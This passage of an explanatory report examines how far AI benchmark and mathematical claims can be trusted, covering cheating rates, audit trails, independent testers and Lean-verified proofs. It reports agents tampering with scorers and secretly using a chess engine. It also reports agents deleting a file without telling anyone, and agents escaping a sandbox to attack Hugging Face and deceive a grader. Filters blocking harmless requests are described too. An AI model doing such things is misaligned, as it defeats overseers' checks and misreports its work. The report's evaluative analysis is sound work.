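In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

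| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and if each scenario had five runs, Astra's 0.8% would be one run out of 125. The order of the top models is therefore uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

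These rates don't show how much of a model's benchmark score is false, because Gray Swan's definition also covers behaviour that has little to do with scores. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate is a good reason to read its transcripts from other tests, such as DeepSWE, but it isn't evidence that the model cheated there.

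Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check its judgements. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Cheating rates also depend on the wording of the rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program, in a test of "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the change is far too large to be luck. Under AISI's definition, a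 model cheats when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, which is hard to judge when the rules are vague.

Detection is another source of error. AISI considers its rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human readers and AI judges can both be unreliable, and so plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks whose use a program can detect. This should give a more reliable count, but only of the shortcuts the tester thought to plant.

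The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A score from those runs would have been a very poor measure of the skill the benchmark was meant to test.

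### The proposal for an audit trail

OpenAI published the totals from its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can work out what a model scored on the sound tasks. A model that passed 585 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks would score 80% overall. Its score on the sound tasks would be 97% if 70 of those passes were on the 200 broken tasks, but only 82% if 150 were.

Ganhotra proposes a rule for such cases, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with:

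- an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't mention;
- the steps taken to limit leakage;
- the remaining uncertainty;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", without describing how it built the test or giving any other company's score. Developers already disclose some of what the trail would contain. For example, Anthropic noted in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 launch that its checks had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench as possibly memorised.

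OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 expert reviews, and the engineers' review of SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430, which a small research group could not afford. But a benchmark needs this review only once, however many models are tested on it, and AI agents can now do much of the work. On SWE-bench Pro, the agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, compared with the engineers' 249.

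A harder objection is that publishing the trail could spoil the test. A public list of hidden requirements would reveal them to future models, and for a private benchmark it could give away the questions. The maker could publish only the totals and the second score, and let an outside auditor see the tasks. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, but that is better than relying only on the developer's word.

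Companies could also object that this would give away trade secrets. Full transcripts can reveal a harness's instructions and the model's reasoning, which competitors could copy or use for training. This is a good argument against making every transcript public, but not against most of Ganhotra's list, which describes the benchmark rather than the model or harness. The objection is stronger for internal benchmarks, which may contain a company's own code.

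Because the trail describes the benchmark, it would not have caught the error in Chen's scores, which came from the way one harness used the grader. Finding that kind of error requires records of the runs themselves. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that sorts the records into those where the evidence supports a pass, those where it doesn't, and those where it is unclear. The score then becomes a range:

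supported passes ÷ all runs, to (supported passes + unclear runs) ÷ all runs.

When Gao and Zhou checked 300 records from a newer version of tau-bench, the verdict did not match the recorded actions in 24 of them. If 60 out of 100 runs were supported passes and 15 were unclear, the score would be 60% to 75%. A developer could publish a range like this without releasing any transcripts, as long as it let someone independent read them.

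## Verified leaderboards and independent testers

Several organisations test other companies' models and publish the scores, so readers don't have to rely only on the developer's own figures. These results still depend on how much access the testers get, who pays for the testing and which rules they follow. The ARC Prize Foundation has written down its rules in unusual detail.

### ARC Prize's testing policy

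When ARC Prize announced its "verified" scores, it explained that self-reported scores were hard to compare because they often came from different tasks and prompts. Its *Official Testing Policy* describes how it produces the verified scores.

Some tasks are public, so that anyone can practise on them. Developers receive the semi-private tasks when the foundation tests their models, so they must agree not to keep any of the data. The foundation accepts that some tasks may leak anyway, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Other rules cover openness and money:

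- The test code and each model's settings are public, and the results pages include replays of the model's games.
- The foundation takes donations from AI labs and names its donors. Sponsors get no access to private tasks and no say in the methods.
- Board members and staff must disclose any shares, advisory roles or job prospects at a lab, and stay out of decisions about that lab's models.
- If a model is already public, the foundation publishes its score within 30 days of finishing the test. If it isn't, the 30 days start when the developer releases it.

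The last rule stops a developer from delaying a bad score until nobody is interested. But if a developer had an early version tested and then never released it, the policy would not require the foundation to publish anything.

Anyone can rerun the public tasks with the foundation's code. The headline scores come from the semi-private tasks, so readers have to trust the foundation for those scores. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but doesn't check individual results.

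The foundation also verifies some open-source systems that others submit. The applicant supplies a notebook that runs with one click. The foundation reads the code and runs it on the private tasks. It accepts the score only if the public and private scores are close enough, because a system tuned to the published tasks would do much worse on unseen ones. The allowed difference is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

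The 3-point limit is very strict. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in each set, so for a system that can solve half of them, the standard error of the difference between its scores on two sets is about 6.5 points. An honest submission from such a system would exceed the limit by chance more than half the time.

The 15-point limit also applies regardless of which score is higher, so a system that scored 14 points better on the public games would pass, even though overfitting would produce such a gap. Under the policy, ARC-AGI-3 scores are expected to be higher on the semi-private games than on the public ones, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored higher on the public games. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

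### The $10,000 limit

The policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published in September 2026 cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. Together they cost about $358,500 at retail prices.

The foundation does not appear to have explained this. Its post on Astra lists the costs but does not mention the limit, and a September copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still said that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run.

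OpenAI's o3 was an exception before Astra. In December 2024, it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by François Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). ARC Prize tested both levels at OpenAI's direction and reported them separately (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). In June 2026, ARC Prize found that Opus 4.8 had exceeded the limit, and it promised a hard maximum for each game. By July, runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were costing more than $20,000.

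A $10,000 limit allows about $182 per game across 55 games. Astra's cheapest run averaged $315 per game, so the foundation must have raised the limit or dropped it. Most likely, the limit became impractical as leading models grew more expensive to test, and nobody updated the policy. The foundation also accepts API credits from labs, so it may have paid much less than the full cost.

According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), the limit is meant to stop labs from raising their scores with sheer computing power. That doesn't seem to have happened with Astra, whose most expensive run scored far lower than its cheapest. Comparing Astra with other models is a bigger problem. The leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so a model stopped at $10,000 could score lower than it would have with Astra's budget.

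The policy also specifies a single run. The money spent on the 12 Astra runs would have paid for 20 runs at the cheapest setting, enough to show how much the score varies.

The foundation noticed that GPT and Gemini models were replying with only an action, which left them no notes to carry forward. In June it rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that their replies would be kept, but it did not retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% with the old prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the new one, so some of the improvement may be due to the prompt.

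### How three other testers work

Epoch AI's database contains both scores it measured and scores reported by others. It runs GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and several other benchmarks itself, most of them many times per model. For benchmarks that would be too expensive to run, it copies scores from official leaderboards or original announcements, links to the source and relies on the benchmark's makers to have checked them.

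Epoch AI lets readers open a log of every question, answer and grading decision for most of its own runs. The main exception is FrontierMath, which has logs for only ten public questions because releasing the others would give away the test. Epoch AI's money comes mainly from philanthropic grants and donations, though some benchmarking projects have had dedicated grants or were commissioned.

The companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI sell data and testing services. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into indices, and says it runs all the tests in its newer industry indices itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Vals AI also runs its own tests, using academic benchmarks, private ones and some from industry partners.

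Commercial testers have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the industry they rank, but early access to models may matter as much as money. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 before its release, in cooperation with Anthropic, so it could publish a score on launch day. A tester that annoyed a developer might lose this access and publish days after readers had seen the developer's own results. There is no sign that this influenced the Fable 5 score, but readers should know about the arrangement, and Artificial Analysis disclosed it.

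### What to score when the model won't answer

Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, gave all these testers the same problem, because a different model could answer some of their requests. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Benchmarks contain a much larger share of difficult science and security questions than ordinary sessions do, and Artificial Analysis recorded a substitution in about 8% of tasks.

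Testers had to decide whose answers to count:

| Tester | What it did about blocked requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers | 64.9 on its main index, first place |
| Vals AI | Published scores with and without Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18% or 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% on those tasks, 22.0% on all tasks |
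| ARC Prize | Did not run its verified tests | No score in June |

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) bases its rankings on the version with substitution. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

The two figures can be combined to estimate how well Fable 5 did on its own. The gap between them, 37.62 points, is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in its place. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.38% of the questions, and got 55.56% of the total right:

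55.56 ÷ 62.38 ≈ 89%.

Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. The 55.56% score fairly measures what a customer would have got without the substitute, but it badly understates the model's knowledge of science. The 93.18% score counts another model's answers as Fable 5's.

The effect of counting refusals as failures depends heavily on the subject. Across Vals AI's whole index, it lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On SRE Bench, Vals AI reported in September that Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with help from other models on 195 of the 262 tasks, but 10.69% when those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while only 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). The overall score of 22.90% doesn't show this difference. The blocked tasks may have been harder, so Fable 5.1 would not necessarily have solved 42% of the whole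 test without refusals.

LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of its biology benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In a typical case, the model had already run four commands. If another model then finishes the task, the result can't be credited to either model alone.

ARC Prize objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage of prompts and answers, which is meant to reveal misuse that only becomes visible across many requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but the foundation's rules require developers to keep nothing. The foundation declined to send its private tasks and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over those tasks.

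Epoch AI did test Fable 5 on FrontierMath, which is also mostly private. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on the hardest one. The filters did not cover mathematics, so substitution was probably less of a problem there.

### What happened to Fable 5 afterwards

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government issued a directive restricting the model because someone had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic suspended access, so nobody outside the company could rerun the tests behind Fable 5's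 scores until access returned on 1 July.

The relaunched model had a new cybersecurity filter, which also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Mercor, a company that supplies experts for training and testing AI, had already tested Fable 5 on its software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. After the relaunch, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported 54.8% and attributed the fall to the new filter. If the second score has a similar margin, the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Because the product kept the same name after it changed, a tester who first ran the benchmark in July could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the June score was inflated.

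Anthropic later loosened the retention rule for some customers. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which large customers store the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

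ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 and 5.1 on its two older benchmarks, and a score of 97.72% for Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation doesn't explain on the page how it resolved its objection to data retention. It most likely received an exemption, since its testing policy still requires one. A hobbyist or a small university group with private questions may not qualify for the same terms.

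### Who paid for FrontierMath

A tester that runs every test itself can still have a conflict of interest if a developer paid for the questions. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3 and its record score on the benchmark.

Critics objected that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said the contract had prevented disclosure until around the time of o3's launch, but admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and been more open.

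No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But even a developer that keeps a promise not to train on a test can benefit from it, for example by trying several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

After the criticism, Epoch AI completed a held-out set of about 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest it had benefited from OpenAI's access. Because the set is rather small, a real advantage could go unnoticed. For a model that scores around 25%, with 50 problems in one group and 250 in the other, a gap of less than about 13 points would not be statistically significant. OpenAI could also have its own mathematicians solve the held-out questions, though this would take much more effort than reading the answers.

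Fable 5's results are mildly reassuring. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest tier, so OpenAI's access did not keep the company ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's own scores could still have been slightly too high.

The main fault was that the funding was disclosed late. People who contributed problems, and anyone who read about the benchmark before December, could not take it into account. ARC Prize also accepts money from the labs it tests, but it publishes a list of its donors.

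### A proposal for outside auditors

In May 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the faults in SWE-bench Verified proposed that outside auditors produce every benchmark score in a model release, pointing out that developers often change their methods between releases. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, then switched to the full set. It later averaged scores over 5 runs for one model, 25 for the next and 5 again for the models after that, but most readers compare the resulting scores anyway.

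Under the proposal, a developer would:

1. give an auditor access to the model at least a week before release, and choose which benchmarks to run;
2. let the auditor test it under standard conditions and, if the developer wishes, in the developer's own harness as well;
3. accept that the auditor will publish both sets of results at launch.

Ideally the auditors would be non-profits that specialise in different subjects. Developers, governments and donors would all fund them, but no auditor would depend on a single funder or give developers seats on its board. Auditors could also run companies' internal tests on rival models without publishing the questions. Until such auditors exist, developers could at least agree on shared methods and publish a joint report.

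The proposal draws on precedents from car safety testing and accounting. Euro NCAP has published crash test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers initially complained that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Taking part is voluntary, but good ratings help sell cars. In accounting, the United States introduced common standards after the Great Depression, and in 2002 created a board to oversee auditors.

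The cost of independent testing is manageable. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 running Fable 5 on one long academic test. At that price, running 20 benchmarks five times each would cost $220,000 per model, and ARC-AGI-3 would add considerably more. Rerunning three rival models under the same conditions would quadruple the bill. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a non-profit can't. Developers would therefore have to provide much of the money, which would make it harder to keep the auditors independent.

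Access is a more serious difficulty, because an AI auditor would get an early copy from the developer, whereas a crash tester can buy the same car as any customer. The released product may differ from that copy, as o3 did, or change later, as Fable 5 did. According to the proposal, confirming that the two versions match is itself a problem. Auditors would at least need to repeat some tests on the released product, and do so again whenever the developer changes the filters.

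A week may also be too short. ARC Prize had time for only one effort level when it tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers could also influence the auditors without having a seat on the board. They would choose the benchmarks, so a model's weakest subjects might never appear in the table. If they could also choose the auditor, lenient auditors would get more work. Companies such as Enron had outside auditors before 2002, and the new accounting oversight board was necessary because those auditors had failed. AI auditors might need similar oversight, which the proposal doesn't include.

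Even with these weaknesses, the plan would fix the most common problem in launch tables, which is that the scores come from different setups. Pre-release testing by Artificial Analysis and METR shows that developers will sometimes give outsiders early access. Under the proposal, governments and large companies could encourage this by refusing to buy models without independent scores. The plan would do less about faulty benchmarks, since an auditor could run SWE-bench Pro correctly and still report passes on broken tasks.

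### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor the main AI laws in California and the European Union require an independent check before a developer publishes a benchmark score. The rules in force mostly concern safety:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks.
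- Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their testing and its results since August 2025, and regulators can ask to see the documents. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them using standardised methods. The public has no general right to see the results.

The EU's code of practice for these models goes further and calls for independent outside evaluators to assess serious risks, with some exceptions, but signing it is voluntary. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and also concerns safety. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would set up government evaluations of frontier models, but none had become law by early December.

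These safety laws would mostly not cover a false claim about a model's result in a game or on a mathematics test. In the United States, consumer protection law is more relevant. It bans deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them.

In 2025, the FTC challenged an accuracy claim by Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado had advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general text, little better than chance. The company had promoted the tool for many kinds of writing, but the underlying model had been developed for academic text.

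The final order, from August 2025, bans Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence, notify customers and send compliance reports to the FTC. The order did not include a fine.

Workado's claim was easier to disprove than most AI companies' claims because outsiders could test the product, and its performance fell far short of the claim. If the gap were smaller, outsiders would need to see the company's evidence, which the rule requires it to have but not to publish. If the FTC treated Anthropic's *FireRed* announcement as advertising, Anthropic would need records to support it but could keep the harness and the full recording private.

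## Proofs, replays and cryptographic records that can be checked without trusting the claimant

Ordinary readers can't demand a company's evidence as the FTC can, but some results contain everything needed to check them. If a model solves an equation, anyone can substitute the answer and see whether it works, regardless of who found it or how many attempts it took.

### A counterexample that fits on three lines

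In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) took its headline from the post.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant is calculated from its derivatives. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

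Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) prints the map that refutes it. It turns (x, y, z) into (F₁, F₂, F₃), where

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since almost every term vanishes. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

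F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different points therefore map to the same point, as does a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). The remaining check is that the determinant is constant. At (0, 0, 0), only the terms z, y and 2x affect the determinant, which is −2. Showing that it is −2 everywhere means multiplying out nine derivatives, which is tedious by hand but takes algebra software a moment.

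Finding the map was much harder. The determinant could have had 1,330 coefficients, and all but one had to be zero. (Tao counts 1,299 such conditions, but the formula in the post gives 1,329.) The three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found a solution.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) is dated 20 July, the day of the announcement. Other people confirmed the result against a version of the conjecture in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in a form computers can check. That version existed before the counterexample, so nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit the result.

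### What Lean checks and what a person still has to read

Most theorems can't be checked by substituting a few numbers, and their proofs are long arguments in which a mistake can go unnoticed for years. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can build on.

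A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof. It can't determine whether the theorem is the one people care about, so a person has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on, and the list of axioms, which the proof assumes without proving. Lean has three standard axioms. A proof can also contain the placeholder "sorry", which marks a missing step, so the reader has to make sure none remain.

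Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem. In a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless because nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse because it can then be proved without establishing the intended result. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd, including the infinitely many zero coefficients above its highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial qualified, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

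The project has fixed 291 faulty statements. In 48% of them, the person writing the formal version had misrepresented the original, for example by leaving out a condition, and in 35% they had missed some subtlety in how Lean treats numbers or operations. Sometimes the original was faulty. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728 on a website of Paul Erdős's questions. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the posted wording was too vague to tell what Erdős had meant. Aristotle produced a new proof two days later, and the problem then counted as solved.

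Faults like these also affect benchmark scores. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some problems in a popular test were easier in their formal versions than in the originals, and a model that proves the easier version still gets full credit. Asking an AI system to review its own statements does not reliably fix this. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three wrong statements survived several rounds of self-review. The system kept failing to finish the proofs and suggested larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

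Reading the statement can take a lot of work. In Buzzard's example, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

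The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was much easier to check in this respect. Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper to read because, as Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

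Eight days earlier Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them within a day:

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
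| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it |

The last question matters because Lean itself can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some mathematicians worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI system do this unless someone asked it to.

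Using several checkers helps, since a proof that exploits a bug in one will probably fail in another. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which accepted the Riemann proof. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, posted *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo, found no errors, and confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms.

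Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose result they were testing. This is less serious than it would be if readers had to rely on Claude's output alone, because the checking programs are public, Rubinstein published the scripts, and many other people got the same result.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proved the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. More people can check a shorter proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

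Few readers will run a checker themselves. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) points out that for everyone else, believing a Lean proof is still basically an appeal to authority. But the authority in this case is dozens of people who ran the same public file and would get a lot of attention for finding an error, whereas readers of the *FireRed* announcement have only Anthropic to rely on.

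People could also be certain that the proof was correct well before they understood it. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof was 265 pages long on 22 November and still depended on thirteen assumptions taken from the Lean version without proof. A proof written in ordinary prose can have the opposite problem, where readers can follow the argument before they can be certain it is correct. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, a 940-page human-written draft of a different proof also appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, as Torres notes.

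### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI provided a way to check only some of the results it released on 6 October 2026. It posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, claiming full or partial solutions to 372 problems. According to Buzzard, about 45% came with some Lean code.

The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A human reader can easily miss a sign error, but it would normally stop a formal proof from compiling.

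Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper's claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal versions were finished. As of mid-November, nobody had checked all of the remaining 250 or so theorems against the four questions, though Buzzard had no reason to think that they would fail.

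Even a complete formal proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Someone who knew only that "the proof compiles in Lean" could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

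Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one estimate, the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls in the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The theorem itself is not in doubt, because OpenAI proved a statement taken almost unchanged from *Formal Conjectures*. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say people still need to review its argument in the usual way.

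DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole release, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that 722 manuscripts at once will overwhelm the few people able to do this. This objection is weak against machine-checked proofs, because a checker can establish that a theorem is true and people need only read its statement. It is much stronger against the 55% of manuscripts that came without code, because somebody has to read those arguments just to find out whether they are correct.

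### What a proof leaves open

A proof file doesn't record how much people helped, so credit depends on their own accounts of how they worked. For the Jacobian counterexample, the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. Quanta, as summarised by Torres, contrasts the months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof with OpenAI's October results, most of which took a single prompt. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result, and lists only "OpenAI" as the author.

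A proof also doesn't reveal a model's failures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems. If so, the 372 on which it made progress are roughly 9% of the total. That is still a remarkable result, but a reader who saw only the successes could not have calculated the rate.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how to report such work. The team chose 68 open problems in advance, allowed $300 for each, and required a formal proof of every solution. The success rate was 3%, or about two problems, which makes the expected cost of a solution

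$300 ÷ 0.03 = $10,000.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only two successes out of 68. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 0.4% to 10%, so the true cost could be anywhere from $3,000 to more than $80,000. In further attempts, the system solved two of the conjectures only once in three tries.

### Replaying a game from its button presses

A finished game can also be checked by replaying it. An emulator is deterministic, so the same game, started from the same state and given the same button presses at the same moments, always plays out the same way. A file of those presses is therefore enough to reproduce an entire playthrough. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns, who plan a game one frame at a time, have long published their runs as such files on sites like TASVideos.

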